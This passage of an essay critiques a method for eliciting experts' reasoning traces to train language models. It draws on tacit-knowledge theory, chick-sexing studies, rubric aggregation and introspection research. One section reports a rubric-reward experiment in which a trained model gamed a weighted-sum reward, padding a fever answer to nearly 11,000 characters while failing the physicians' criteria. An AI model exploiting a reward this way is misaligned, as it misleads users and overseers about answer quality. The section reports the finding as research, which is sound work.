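If the laboratory had three such decisions and divided ten hours of the expert's time among them in proportion to the divergence, it would spend over eight hours on the decision where the model's prediction leans towards the wrong option, about an hour and three quarters on the one where the prediction is evenly split, and three minutes on the one where it nearly matches her judgment. That seems sensible, and it gives the laboratory a stated reason for everything it skips.

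Zou and Xu don't say whether the 0.9 stands for how sure the editor feels, how often she would choose that option on different days, or what share of editors would agree with her. In practice a laboratory will often have only one choice from her and treat it as certain. If the model is evenly split, the rule then gives a score of one bit instead of the true 0.53. If the editor is evenly split too, the true divergence is zero, but the score is still one bit. The laboratory therefore can't distinguish a decision where she knows something the model doesn't from one where she has no preference. It would ask her to explain both, and she seems likely to invent a reason for the second.

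More choices would help, but the laboratory would need a lot of them. If she favours one option nine times in ten, ten independent choices will split nine to one only 39 per cent of the time. About 35 per cent of the time she will pick the same option all ten times and appear certain. She will also remember her earlier answers, so the choices won't be independent. The laboratory could ask ten editors once each, but that would measure the profession's judgment instead of hers.

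A large divergence may also mean that the expert is wrong. The formula does not distinguish a model that lacks her insight from an editor with an odd taste or a mistaken belief. Zou and Xu exclude personal preferences, giving a dislike of second-person narration as their example. Yet an editor with that dislike would reject passages to which a model trained on a wide range of writing gives a high probability, and the rule would put those passages near the top of the list. A second editor could help identify such cases. If she agrees with the first, the model is probably missing something, and if she agrees with the model, the first editor's verdict is more likely to be a quirk. However, two editors who trained at the same publishing house might share the quirk.

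Even with good estimates, the rule only selects which decisions the editor explains. It doesn't help her decide which reasons to leave out of the trace.

### Choosing among things one cannot list

Choosing what to drop seems to require knowing what is there. The editor can't decide to leave out a cue that she doesn't know she uses. After the filming, the researchers asked the colonoscopy surgeons whether their description had been complete and what they might have left out, and again told them to be thorough. The surgeons still did not cover everything.

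Zou and Xu come close to making this objection. They reason that if no procedure can fully bring out tacit knowledge, then the ability to elicit it "is itself a tacit skill", which no procedure can capture either. They conclude that a laboratory should put its effort into choosing the right people instead of refining the method, and they list six characteristics to look for, such as caring more about the truth than about one's authority. This may be good advice for getting better traces, but the reasoning behind it weakens their claim that they choose what is lost. If Zou relies on a skill he can't describe when he decides which questions to ask, he can't fully say what he passed over or why, so some of the loss is passive.

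Experts can often say what kind of information they are leaving out even when they can't put the information itself into words. When an editor says "This sentence doesn't read right" but can't explain why, the sentence and her verdict are still recorded, and only her reason is missing. The laboratory can count such cases, keep the verdicts for training on her preferences, and test the model on them separately. It could do none of this if the interviewer had quietly moved on to a decision she found easier to explain. Choosing and declaring some of the omissions is therefore better than choosing none, provided that nobody assumes the list is complete.

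The reply doesn't cover omissions like the surgeons', which nobody flagged at the time. A laboratory can detect those only by their effects. Suppose it tests the model on 100 new sentences, and the editor can give no reason for her verdict on 20 of them. If the model disagrees with her on ten of those 20 and on only four of the other 80, the declared omission accounts for most of the disagreements. If it disagrees on 16 of the other 80, the list doesn't explain those 16. Some may be her own slips or failures of training, but the rest point to missing reasons that nobody had noticed and that she could perhaps have given.

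## Which kinds of judgment resist being written as reusable reasons

Whether the editor could have supplied those missing reasons depends on why they are missing. She may be unable to put a reason into words. She may be able to state it but never have done so, because it seemed too obvious or nobody asked. She may state it clearly without improving the model, because the model has already learned it or cannot use it. Or her reason may apply only to the sentence she is editing, as when she keeps a clumsy phrase because the hero's mother used it on page 12. People who say that expertise "can't be written down" often treat these four cases as one, although each calls for a different response.

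| Condition | How it would show | What the laboratory could do |
|---|---|---|
| The expert cannot say it | Every attempt to state the reason fails | Collect her verdicts instead |
| Nobody has said it yet | A new question or a second observer brings it out | Keep asking, or study the cases themselves |
| The learner gains nothing from it | The model's verdicts are the same with and without it | Spend her time on other decisions |
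| It fits only one case | The model gets that case right and new ones wrong | Collect verdicts on many more cases |

A rule can be true and still be useless to someone learning the skill it describes. Polanyi worked out that a cyclist who is tipping over by an angle α should steer towards that side, along a curve whose radius is proportional to v²/α, where v is the speed. Nobody can ride by calculating this, but the sociologist Harry Collins pointed out that a robot with faster reactions might, as Thornton recounts in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* (2013). Whether a reason teaches anything therefore depends on the learner. A language model may learn from a remark that is useless to a trainee editor, and may already have learned what trainees find helpful.

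No experiment can show that a reason is impossible to state, because the next attempt might succeed even after a hundred have failed. Zou and Xu hold that the judgment that a sentence doesn't read right cannot be put into words "in principle". Any such claim needs an argument as well as a record of failed attempts.

### Testing the three exclusions

Zou and Xu give a different reason for each of their three exclusions. Their example of a working habit is "write the ending before the opening", which they call "pure procedural knowledge". Psychologists usually apply that term to practised skills, such as those the surgeons could not fully describe. But the example is ordinary advice. It is six words long, and a writer could apply it right away to any story with an ending.

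Zou and Xu leave out such advice because it doesn't explain why one passage is better than another, which is what they want the model to learn. They don't claim that the advice is unteachable. The exclusion is reasonable for their aim, but the order of work might matter a great deal when training a model to write whole novels.

Zou and Xu might reply that the two aims come to the same thing. They argue that a language model uses one set of probabilities both to judge a passage and to write one, so that training it to judge also trains it to write. Probability theory even seems to make the order of writing irrelevant, since

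P(opening) × P(ending | opening) = P(ending) × P(opening | ending).

If a model's probabilities were perfectly consistent, it would produce the same range of stories whichever end it started from. Real models learn mostly by predicting what comes next, and nothing guarantees that their probabilities agree in both directions. A model that writes the ending first and then an opening to fit it may well produce a different story than it would writing from beginning to end. Zou and Xu's argument covers only cases where the model judges and writes from the same context, and writing the ending first changes the context. They also did not test what their model writes.

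They exclude preferences, such as a dislike of second-person narration, on the ground that a preference does not "generalize across samples". But their own example does, because the dislike applies to every second-person passage the editor reads. One sentence also conveys all of it, so it is about as reusable as a reason can be, although it may not generalise across editors.

Whether to keep the editor's dislike of the second person in the training data depends on whose judgment the laboratory wants. Suppose 10 of 100 passages are in the second person, and she rejects all ten, while most of her colleagues would accept four of them. A model will match her decisions on those four only if it is trained with her dislike; otherwise it will match her colleagues'. If a publisher wants submissions sorted as its chief editor would sort them, her dislike is part of what it is paying for. Her dislike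 also isn't statistical noise, because she applies it every time.

Zou and Xu never quite decide whether to copy their expert or to align the model with creative quality. Their traces come from one expert, and they measure a trace's value by how far the model's probabilities are from his, which suggests copying. Yet they describe the result as aligning the model with creative quality. An elicitor who dismisses a remark as personal taste may miss a reason behind it. An editor, for example, may dislike second-person narration because readers resist being told what they feel. That reason is a claim about readers, one of the three kinds of knowledge Zou and Xu most want.

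The remaining kind of judgment is sensory intuition, such as "this sentence doesn't read right." A model can learn from such verdicts without reasons, as models have learned the taste of investors and researchers from their decisions. So Zou and Xu's conclusion that this intuition offers a model almost nothing to learn doesn't follow from their premise that nobody can turn it into reusable reasons.

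Zou and Xu's premise is also hard to reconcile with the rest of their work. Their interview method is based on the assumption that an expert who falls silent has not yet been asked in the right way. They also leave to future research whether their approach can cover small choices of craft such as sentence rhythm. But a sentence that doesn't read right may well have a fault of rhythm, so they leave open a question that they elsewhere rule out in principle. The word "reusable" adds to the confusion. If the editor manages to say that the stress falls on the wrong word, she has given a reason. If that reason doesn't help with the next sentence, the difficulty is in transferring it rather than stating it.

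### Why knowledge stays tacit

In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, the sociologist Harry Collins distinguishes between the reasons people leave things unsaid. He came to the subject in the early 1970s by studying scientists trying to build a new type of laser. None succeeded using written sources alone, and everyone who built a working copy had spoken to somebody who already had one. Collins later concluded that he had been mixing up three kinds of tacit knowledge.

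Relational tacit knowledge is unsaid "for no deep reason", for example because someone is keeping a secret or an expert doesn't realise what the learner needs to be told. Somatic tacit knowledge depends on the human body, as in cycling or touch typing. Collective tacit knowledge is what people pick up by living in a society, such as a sense of which behaviour is acceptable and when. Collins thinks that people could in principle make the first two kinds explicit, but not the collective kind, "as far as we can foresee".

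He stresses that the three usually occur together. Machines can do much of a master baker's work, but someone still has to judge how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and remain acceptable, and the people who eat bread set that standard. The editor's verdict is probably a similar mixture. Part of her reason may be something she thought too obvious to mention. Another part may be her ear for rhythm, which is presumably what Zou and Xu mean by "sensory". A third part is her sense of what readers currently accept as good prose, which changes with the language. Better questions should bring out at least the relational part, so it is a mistake to dismiss the whole judgment because of the other two.

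Collins claims that nobody can write collective knowledge down as rules, but a language model trained on an enormous amount of a society's writing may have absorbed some of that society's standards without such rules. If so, a vague remark from the editor, such as "this reads like a translation", could be enough to direct the model to a standard it has already learned. Experiments are needed to find out how often this happens.

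One of Thornton's two objections to Collins concerns the laser. A wire called the top lead had to be short, and some early builders kept it short only because they were copying a design that worked, without knowing that the length mattered. Thornton doubts that this counts as knowledge, since nobody knew it. He may be right, but the case is still instructive for a laboratory, because no interview with those builders could have revealed that the lead had to be short, even though anyone who copied their work got it right.

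His other objection is that Collins classifies tasks when he should classify what people know. On Collins's account, if a robot can ride a bicycle by formula, then cycling is "not quite so tacit after all", although no human cyclist's knowledge has changed. This is a good criticism of a theory of human knowledge, but it matters less here because the learner is a machine, and the laboratory needs to know whether a machine could carry out the task from an explicit statement.

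### Rules for applying rules

Collins is pessimistic about the collective kind partly because "rules can never contain all the rules for their own application." He takes the point from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who asked what it is to understand a series of numbers. Suppose a teacher writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and tells a pupil to go on in the same way. Most pupils write 10. If one does not, the teacher may add the rule "keep adding a 2", and the pupil may then write 82, 822, 8222, adding a 2 to the end. The teacher can rule this out with another instruction, but the pupil might misread that one as well.

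Ryle's chess player, who knew every maxim and still played badly, illustrates the same regress. Julia Tanney explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That* that unconscious rules don't escape it, because following a recipe or a map is itself something people do well or badly and improve at with practice. Anyone who explains a skill as rule-following must still explain how the person follows the rules well. Hertzberg (2023), in *Acting Automatically*, concludes that people must be able to exercise at least some skills with no guidance at all.

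An editor's rules also take judgment to apply. "Cut any adverb that repeats the verb" is useful advice, but the person applying it has to see that "whispered quietly" repeats itself and "whispered hoarsely" does not. A longer rule might define repetition, but someone would still have to judge whether a phrase fits the definition.

The regress argument seems sound, but it applies to every rule, so it gives Zou and Xu no reason to exclude the judgment that a sentence doesn't read right while keeping others. It applies as much to "keep adding 2", which teachers convey successfully every day, as to a remark about prose. Thornton quotes Wittgenstein's observation that a doubt about how to continue a series may be possible without anyone actually having it. Pupils who share enough of their teacher's habits carry on correctly. The regress does show that a written reason works only for a receiver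 who can already do part of the task, and a pretrained language model can often do a good deal of it.

### Chick sexing

For many years chick sexing seemed to be a skill that nobody could explain. Egg producers want to separate female chicks from males as early as possible, because males cost money to feed and lay no eggs. Day-old chicks look almost identical. A professional sexer opens the chick's vent, spends about half a second looking at a pinhead-sized bump called the bead, and sorts about 1,000 chicks an hour with more than 98 per cent accuracy. *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) reports that experts claim they often have no idea how they decide, and quotes one who recalled a colleague saying, "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel."

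The psychologist Irving Biederman had looked at a published set of 18 photographs of male and female chicks, on and off, for almost two decades without finding the difference. *Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (Biederman and Shiffrar, 1987) describes how he and Margaret Shiffrar found it. They watched and interviewed Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, and asked him to circle the important area in each photograph. By comparing the circled areas, the researchers themselves worked out that the male bead bulged outwards while the female bead was flat or hollow. When they showed Carlson a sketch of this contrast, he agreed that it told the sexes apart.

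They turned it into one page of instructions that took about a minute to read. The page told readers to find two large lobes near the bottom of the picture and look between the ends of the lobes or slightly above them. It said a male would look round, like a ball or a watermelon, and a female would look flattish or pointed, like an upside-down pine tree. Students and staff at one university sorted the 18 photographs, read the page and sorted them again in a new order. At another university, 16 people sorted them twice without instructions. Nobody learned their score between the two rounds. Five professional sexers with an average of 24 years' experience sorted the same photographs.

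| Group | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Novices who read the page | 60.5% correct | 84% correct |
| Novices who did not | 59.0% | 54.1% |
| Professionals | 72% | – |

The researchers also compared which photographs each group got wrong. The correlation between the novices' and the professionals' accuracy on each photograph rose from 0.21 before the instructions to 0.82 afterwards, where 1 is a perfect match. The novices now made many of the professionals' mistakes as well as their correct judgments, which suggests that both groups were relying on much the same cue.

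The result does not show that novices who read instructions for a minute are better at sexing chicks than professionals with 24 years of experience. The professionals scored far below their usual level because the photographs came from a study of rare and difficult types. They had also never worked from pictures, and with a live chick they can press on the bead to see how its shape changes. Biederman and Shiffrar calculate that if each type had appeared in the test as often as it does among real chicks, the professionals would have scored about 84 per cent and the instructed novices about 90.

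An accuracy of 90 per cent would be poor in a hatchery. One hatchery in the 1960s paid its sexers one cent for each correct chick and charged them 35 cents for each mistake, so a sexer needed 97.2 per cent accuracy to break even and would lose $2.60 on every hundred chicks at 90 per cent. The professionals estimated that they had needed two or three months to reach 95 per cent, but two to six years to reach their best, because the remaining errors involved rare types. Biederman and Shiffrar suspect that the simple contrast is hard to see in these types, and that the useful cue depends on what else is present. They suggest teaching them with an album of labelled pictures. A short written reason thus captured most of the visual skill, but the last few per cent may require examples.

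The skill may also have been less mysterious than its reputation suggests. Some of the professionals already described males as "round" and females as "pointy", and they all knew to look at the bead. But none recalled seeing a simple diagram during training, when they sorted live birds while an expert checked the results. In Collins's terms, much of the visual knowledge was relational, and nobody had needed to state it because the apprenticeship worked.

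Chick sexing is therefore a good reason to doubt that expert judgment is impossible "in principle" to put into words, but it is only weak evidence that an editor's judgment of prose can be written down as successfully. Anyone can check a chick's sex by cutting the bird open, and the sign of it is in one place. An editor's verdict can't be checked that way, the reason for it may lie anywhere in the chapter, and trying to describe what she perceives may change what she perceives.

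### Judging a passage as a whole

Horsey argues that even judgments that seem instantaneous depend on separate cues. Birdwatchers can often name a distant bird by its overall look, or "jizz", without being able to list its features. People likewise feel that they recognise printed words whole. But when experiments asked readers whether a word named a flower, they often accepted "rows", so they must have turned the letters into sounds and arrived at "rose". If the editor's judgment works this way too, it has parts that she might eventually identify, though that would still leave the problem of how they combine.

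Zou and Xu make this their main objection to rubrics. They argue that separate scores cannot recover the judgment of the whole, just as the distributions of individual variables (the marginals) do not determine their joint distribution. The flippant deathbed scene illustrates this. Suppose farces and deathbed scenes are equally common, and half of each are flippant. One editor wants the tone to match the scene, and another likes it to clash.

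| Passage | Editor who wants a match | Editor who wants a clash |
|---|---|---|
| Farce, flippant | Accept | Reject |
| Farce, solemn | Reject | Accept |
| Deathbed, flippant | Reject | Accept |
| Deathbed, solemn | Accept | Reject |

Both editors accept half the flippant passages and half the solemn ones, half the farces and half the deathbed scenes. These rates don't distinguish the two editors, although they disagree about every passage. No weighted sum can reproduce either editor's decisions. Suppose a flippant tone scores t points and a deathbed scene scores s. The first editor accepts the flippant farce, which scores t, and the solemn deathbed scene, which scores s. She rejects the solemn farce, which scores 0, and the flippant deathbed scene, which scores t + s. Both pairs total t + s. If every accepted passage scored higher than every rejected one, the accepted pair would have the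 larger total, so no choice of t and s works.

This is a real limitation, but Zou and Xu misdescribe it. They say that a rubric with a weighted sum assumes its dimensions are conditionally independent, meaning that once the verdict is known, one dimension gives no further information about another. Such independence would make adding suitable scores exactly right, but adding does not require it. The earlier expert, who accepts when cue a holds along with b or c, is a counterexample. A weighted sum that gives two points for a and one each for b and c, and accepts at three points or more, reproduces her verdict for all eight combinations of cues. But b and c are not independent among the three combinations she accepts. Each holds in two of the three, so if they were independent, both would hold in four-ninths of accepted cases, but both hold in only one-third.

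Even where a plain sum fails, a rubric can list the interaction as a separate criterion. "The tone suits the scene" can be a line in a rubric, and in the example that line alone settles every verdict. But it is hard to know which interactions to list. Six criteria form 15 pairs, and 18, the most that the second level of Zou and Xu's failed tree could hold, form 153, not counting groups of three. Nobody would score them all, so someone has to know which ones matter, and the expert may not be able to say.

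Zou and Xu describe trouble like their own elsewhere in the industry, where annotators must give each fictional character one of 20 or 30 labels such as "scheming" or "doormat". These accounts are plausible, but Zou and Xu could easily have measured their own failure. Their annotators could have recorded an overall verdict on each passage before scoring its parts. The team could then have looked for the combination of scores that best predicted the verdicts, and whatever that combination failed to predict would have shown how much the tree lost.

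Zou and Xu compare their change of method to a shift in speech recognition in the 1970s and 1980s, when Frederick Jelinek's team at IBM stopped writing linguists' rules into its programs and let statistical models learn from examples of language. The comparison does little to support their case, because those models learned without linguists explaining their reasoning. If the lesson carries over to fiction, it favours training on the editor's verdicts at least as much as on her reasons.

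Unlike a rubric, a reasoning trace can capture interactions without anyone having to predict them, as when the editor remarks in passing that a joke would be fine in a farce but not at this deathbed. With a rubric, though, someone checks every item every time, whereas an expert talking freely mentions only what occurs to her.

### Training on rubric scores

The Rubrics as Rewards method, which Zou and Xu cite as a typical industrial use of weighted sums, worked best without them. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or scientific question. A second model graded answers against these criteria to provide the training reward. In one version, the grader checked each criterion separately and a formula added up the weighted results. In another, the grader read all the criteria and gave the answer a single score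 from 1 to 10. The single score produced the strongest results overall, and the researchers describe fixed weights as potentially brittle.

Their results still favour writing criteria down. On a test of medical conversations, a model trained with single scores from a grader that had no criteria earned 23.9 per cent, compared with 35.9 per cent for one trained with criteria. Criteria written for each question worked better than one generic list applied to every question.

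*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a more recent experiment, changed only how the criteria were combined. It trained a small model to answer medical questions, then measured coverage and appropriateness. Coverage was the model's score on detailed criteria like those used in training. Appropriateness was its score on physician-written criteria kept out of training, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

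| Reward used in training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum of the criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Groups of criteria that must all hold | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One score for the whole list | 34.9 | 36.7 |

Training on the weighted sum improved coverage and halved appropriateness. The researchers attribute this to the scoring, in which a reminder to drink water can score as much as a correct decision about whether the patient needs an ambulance, and is far easier to produce. The trained model answered "My baby has a fever" with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. Changing the weights did not help, and shortening the answers helped very little. Combining the criteria differently, without changing their wording, recovered between a third and two-fifths of the lost appropriateness.

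This supports Zou and Xu's suspicion of sums, but in the same experiment, training on a weighted sum raised appropriateness in writing by 16 points. Two AI judges that saw no rubric preferred the trained model's writing to the original model's almost every time. The researchers don't know why. AI judges are a poor substitute for a fiction editor, so their preference is weak evidence of literary quality. Still, the result is the opposite of what one would expect from Zou and Xu's argument, and writing is their own field.

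Researchers have also begun to build interactions into the reward. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, draw a graph of which criteria depend on which others. Suppose an answer scores 0.9 for its use of evidence, but the probability that its facts are right is only 0.1. A plain sum would give the full 0.9 for evidence, and a strict rule would give nothing. Their method treats correct facts as a strong prerequisite and lets the answer keep a fifth of the credit if they are wrong, which gives

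0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 0.25.

One model trained this way averaged 72.6 across three tests in medicine, writing and law, compared with 66.4 for the plain sum and 64.0 for the strict rule. On the writing test, the score rose from 74.1 to 79.6. A rubric can therefore represent some of the dependence that Zou and Xu say it must lose, and doing so seems to help.

*From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the criteria and the separate judgments fixed and found no consistent gain from combining the judgments in a hierarchy or with different weights. But it tested the grading of answers, and a weak formula may do more harm in training, where the model can learn to exploit it. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) argues for separate scores because, when a grader gives one verdict on six equally important criteria, an improvement in originality accounts for only a sixth of the difference between two answers,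 and changes in the other five can hide it. That is a sensible point about how fast a model learns, but the calculation assumes that overall quality is a weighted sum of the criteria, which Zou and Xu deny.

All these rubrics depend on a person or model that can name the criteria and the connections between them. An editor who can say only that a paragraph doesn't work as a whole has named neither, and her reasoning trace would lack them too.

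## What questioning draws out of an expert, and what it invents

When an editor says only that a paragraph doesn't work as a whole, the obvious response is to keep asking her why. She will probably give an answer eventually. It may be a step she had skipped, which is what the elicitor hopes for, or a rationalisation that she may believe as firmly as the elicitor does.

### Reasons that had no effect

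Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. In one experiment, which is close to an editor's work, they gave 152 psychology students an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, in which a drunken woman accidentally lets her baby drown while washing her. Some students read the extract as Updike wrote it. For others, the researchers cut a description of the baby's messy crib, a description of the baby herself, or both. The students then rated the extract's emotional impact. The cuts made no detectable difference, with average ratings less than 0.1 apart on a seven-point scale.

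The researchers then showed the students the two descriptions and asked how each had affected the extract's impact. Of those who had read about the crib, 86 per cent said it had made the extract more powerful. Students who had read the extract without the descriptions predicted almost exactly the same effects. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups were judging whether such a description would plausibly move a reader. That judgment relies on a general theory about readers that anyone could apply, though making it may feel like looking inward. Polanyi had written that we know more than we can tell, and Nisbett and Wilson added that "we sometimes tell more than we can know."

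Showing someone a passage and asking about its effect suggests that it had one, and Nisbett and Wilson concede that this may have influenced the answers. Opposite effects on different readers can also cancel out in an average. Still, if 86 per cent of the students had been right about the crib passage, the average rating should have been higher with it than without it.

People can also give the right reason without having observed it in themselves. In another study that Nisbett and Wilson report, women read a job application in which the researchers had varied five facts, such as whether the applicant had an excellent academic record or had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The women's accounts of what had affected their rating of her intelligence correlated 0.94 with the actual effects. But people who read only a summary of each fact, not the application, guessed the effects just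 as well, at 0.98. The women's accounts of what had affected how much they liked the applicant correlated −0.31 with the actual effects. These figures come from group averages over only five facts, so some individuals may still have known what influenced them. But the figures support Nisbett and Wilson's proposed standard that a report is evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

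A laboratory could apply the same standard to its traces by giving a model each passage with the editor's verdict and having it write the reason. If a model trained on these guessed reasons predicted her verdicts on new passages as well as one trained on her own reasons, her explanations would have added nothing beyond her verdicts, even if every one was true.

### Thinking aloud and explaining

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, accepted most of these findings but denied that they discredit everything people say about their thinking. In their model, people can reliably report only what they are attending to or remember attending to. If the editor's thought is already in words, she can say it. If it is an image, she has to put it into words, which may slow her thinking without changing its course. But if someone asks for her reasons, she may have to work out something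 she never attended to, and her answer is then new thinking rather than a report of what she thought before.

Ericsson and Simon found that what people say during a task usually fits what they do. Don Dulany and Daniel O'Connell, for instance, analysed an experiment in which people stated a rule for sorting a card and then placed it. People put the card somewhere other than where they had said they would in only 11 of 34,408 trials. Nisbett and Wilson's participants, by contrast, were asked about causes, often after a delay, and could answer without remembering anything about their own thinking. Some had to say how they would have reacted in different circumstances. Ericsson and Simon point out that such a question "can never tap subjects' memories for their cognitive processes", because the imagined circumstances were never part of those processes.

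They also describe a boy who played a wheel of fortune in an experiment by Ragnar Rommetveit and Steinar Kvale. Patterns on display signalled whether he would win, and he had learned to predict the result correctly. When the experimenters asked how the winning patterns differed from the losing ones, he said he didn't know. They pressed him, and he finally gave a description that did not match the actual signals. He could predict the result without knowing how he did it, and the extra questioning only added a false explanation.

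The difference between thinking aloud and explaining has held up well. *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?* (Fox, Ericsson and Best, 2011) combined 94 studies with almost 3,500 participants, comparing people who talked during a task with people who did it in silence. Thinking aloud had a correlation of −0.03 with performance, which is indistinguishable from zero. Asking people to describe or explain what they were doing improved their performance on average. Both kinds of talking tended to slow people down.

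If explaining makes the editor more careful, her verdicts may be better than usual. But the trace then describes how she judges when asked for reasons, and the laboratory may have hired her for the judgments she normally makes without having to explain them.

Thinking aloud avoids this problem but produces much less material. According to Ericsson and Simon, people recognise things without being aware of intermediate steps, so an editor who thinks aloud while reading may say "no" at a bad sentence and carry on. They quote the psychologist Karl Duncker's remark that a record of thinking aloud is "relatively reliable only for what it positively contains". Asking for explanations will recover some of the missing steps, along with an unknown number of invented ones. It would help if the elicitor had the editor think aloud on fresh pages first, asked questions only afterwards, and labelled the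 two kinds of material separately.

### When explaining changes the verdict

Asking for reasons can also affect the judgment itself. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had 49 students rate strawberry jams and compared their ratings with those of expert tasters. The average correlation with the experts' ratings was 0.55 for students who only tasted the jams and 0.11 for students who first analysed why they felt as they did about each one. In a second experiment, 243 students chose between university courses. Some analysed their reasons, and others rated every attribute of every course, which is much like filling in a rubric. Both groups' choices agreed less with expert opinion than those of students who did neither.

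Wilson and Schooler argue that analysing reasons draws people's attention to the wrong criteria. A student may mention that a jam is lumpy because lumpiness is easy to name, then rate the jam lower for it, even though it had little to do with how much she enjoyed the taste. An editor might similarly point to a repeated word because it is easy to see, and come to believe that the repetition spoiled the sentence.

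The participants were students, not professional tasters. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) expect giving reasons to change people's attitudes most when they know little about the subject, so an editor with 20 years' experience should be harder to sway. But the elicitor will press her hardest on the sentences she finds most difficult to explain, and nobody seems to have tested whether experience makes her judgments of those sentences harder to sway too.

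Research on faces has found a similar effect, called verbal overshadowing. In 1990 Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler showed people a video of a bank robbery. Some then described the robber in writing, while others did an unrelated writing task. Those who had described him were about 25 percentage points less likely to pick him out of a line-up. Later studies found smaller effects, so Alogna, Attaya, Aucoin and colleagues (2014), in *Registered Replication Report*, repeated the experiment in 31 laboratories. Participants spent five minutes either describing the robber or listing countries and their capitals, then tried to pick him out of eight faces.

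The researchers meant people to do a crossword for 20 minutes before writing the description, but the instructions mistakenly put the crossword afterwards. In this version, describing the robber reduced correct identifications by only 4 percentage points. When 22 of the laboratories repeated the experiment in the intended order, with the line-up straight after the description, the reduction was 16 points. The effect is therefore real but smaller than in the original experiment, and it depends heavily on timing. The results don't show why timing matters, because people in the second version described the robber when their memory of him was older and also had less time to recover from describing him before the line-up.

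Ericsson (2002) interprets verbal overshadowing using the framework he developed with Simon, which fits the procedure well. Participants were told to describe all the robber's facial features and to keep going for the full five minutes. Rather than voicing passing thoughts, they had to find words for things they might never have attended to separately.

Unlike a witness recalling a robber's face, an editor can look again at the sentence she is describing. The studies still suggest two easy precautions. The elicitor should record the editor's verdict before asking for any reason, and should not collect verdicts on new passages right after a long session of explaining.

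### How Zou and Xu conduct an interview

Interviewers were trying to limit invention long before language models existed. In the Critical Decision Method, which Gary Klein and colleagues published in 1989, the interviewer asks an expert, such as a fire commander, about one difficult incident he handled himself. They go over it several times. First the commander tells the story. Then they establish the order of events and the points where he might have acted differently. Finally, the interviewer asks what he noticed, expected and considered at each point. The commander can then answer from particular memories instead of a general theory of firefighting, although he is still explaining after the event.

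Zou and Xu call this method a forerunner of their BC Protocol, which also focuses on one decision at a time. Before a session, they agree on what to discuss, but Zou prepares no questions. He should know enough about fiction to follow Xu, but not so much that he takes for granted what Xu does. They talk as equals and avoid deferential language because they believe an expert treated as an authority starts delivering polished conclusions.

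Zou's main job is to notice missing steps. Zou and Xu note that someone with a basic scientific education can often see a gap in a physicist's argument, but a questioner without a feeling for fiction may not notice that the expert has skipped a step. So the method depends more on the questioner's own taste when a field's expertise is harder to put into words.

When they edit the transcript, they keep its hesitations but remove small talk, minor follow-up questions, and fragments whose reasoning is incomplete. But a fragment in which Xu insists on a verdict and can't complete the argument for it may be the clearest sign of tacit knowledge in the recording. Removing questions also makes it harder to tell whether Xu volunteered a reason or produced it only when asked a third time. They could easily keep that information beside the trace, even if the model never saw it.

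### Changing an unstated premise

Zou and Xu consider counterfactual probing their most powerful kind of question. The questioner changes something the expert has assumed without saying so, and asks what would follow. Suppose Xu says a detective story should hold back a certain clue until the last chapter because it would give away the murderer. He is assuming that readers don't already know who did it. Zou might ask, "What if the murder had happened in front of them on page one?" Xu would have to reconsider, and might say the clue should come early, because the suspense now lies in whether the detective will notice it. The trace would then include the original advice and a condition it depends on.

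Under their guidance, Zou waits until Xu has finished a thought and asks at most one such question about each stretch of reasoning. He should ask about a claim the conclusion depends on, which he can identify by reversing the claim and seeing whether the argument fails. He should not merely turn around something Xu has already said. He can leave the question open or offer a deliberately wrong answer for Xu to correct.

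Hypothetical questions can be an efficient way to learn how an expert would judge cases nobody has shown her, but much depends on which questions are asked. The three-cue expert accepts a passage when a holds along with b or c. Suppose she has accepted a passage in which all three cues hold, and the elicitor asks about removing each one in turn. She would reject the passage without a, but she would accept it without b, because c still holds, and without c, because b still holds. Her answers are correct but suggest that only a matters. A learner that used only a would agree with her in seven of the eight possible cases. To discover that she also needs at least one of b and c, the elicitor would have to ask about removing both together, or start from a passage that has only one of them. Someone who doesn't yet know that b and c can replace each other is unlikely to think of doing either.

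That example assumes that she answers correctly, but the Updike experiment is a reason to doubt it. "How would the extract have affected you without the description of the crib?" is a counterfactual question, and most students seem to have got it wrong. Ericsson and Simon's objection also applies, because Xu cannot remember how he judged a story he has only just been asked to imagine. Zou and Xu believe that the question brings out alternatives the expert has already considered and rejected. Sometimes it may. But they say that the best questions concern premises he never stated and may not have noticed, and then he is more likely to be reasoning about the alternative for the first time.

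His answer may still be useful to a laboratory that wants his judgment rather than a history of his thoughts, because it is a new judgment about a new case. But the laboratory should treat it as a prediction of his verdict until it has written the altered passage, shown it to him, and heard his actual verdict.

The same procedure can test an ordinary reason. If the editor says that a sentence fails because the stress falls on the wrong word, someone can move the stress, change as little else as possible, and slip the new version into a batch of passages a few weeks later. If she still rejects it, her reason was probably wrong or incomplete. If she accepts it, the reason gains some support, although the rewrite may have fixed something else by accident. This takes much longer than asking a question, so a laboratory might test only a random sample of reasons, but even a small sample would give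 some idea of how many are invented.

Decoys carry an extra risk. An expert may reject one that contradicts his view, as Zou and Xu intend, but he may also adopt one that merely sounds plausible. A 1931 experiment by Norman Maier illustrates this. Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie the ends together. Most failed to find one of the solutions, which was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. Maier would then set a cord swinging by brushing against it, seemingly by accident, and people typically found the answer within 45 seconds. Before giving some of them this hint, he showed them a weight twirling on a cord, which he had already found didn't help. Nisbett and Wilson report that everyone in that group credited the twirling weight and denied that the swinging cord had played any part.

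### Deciding when to stop

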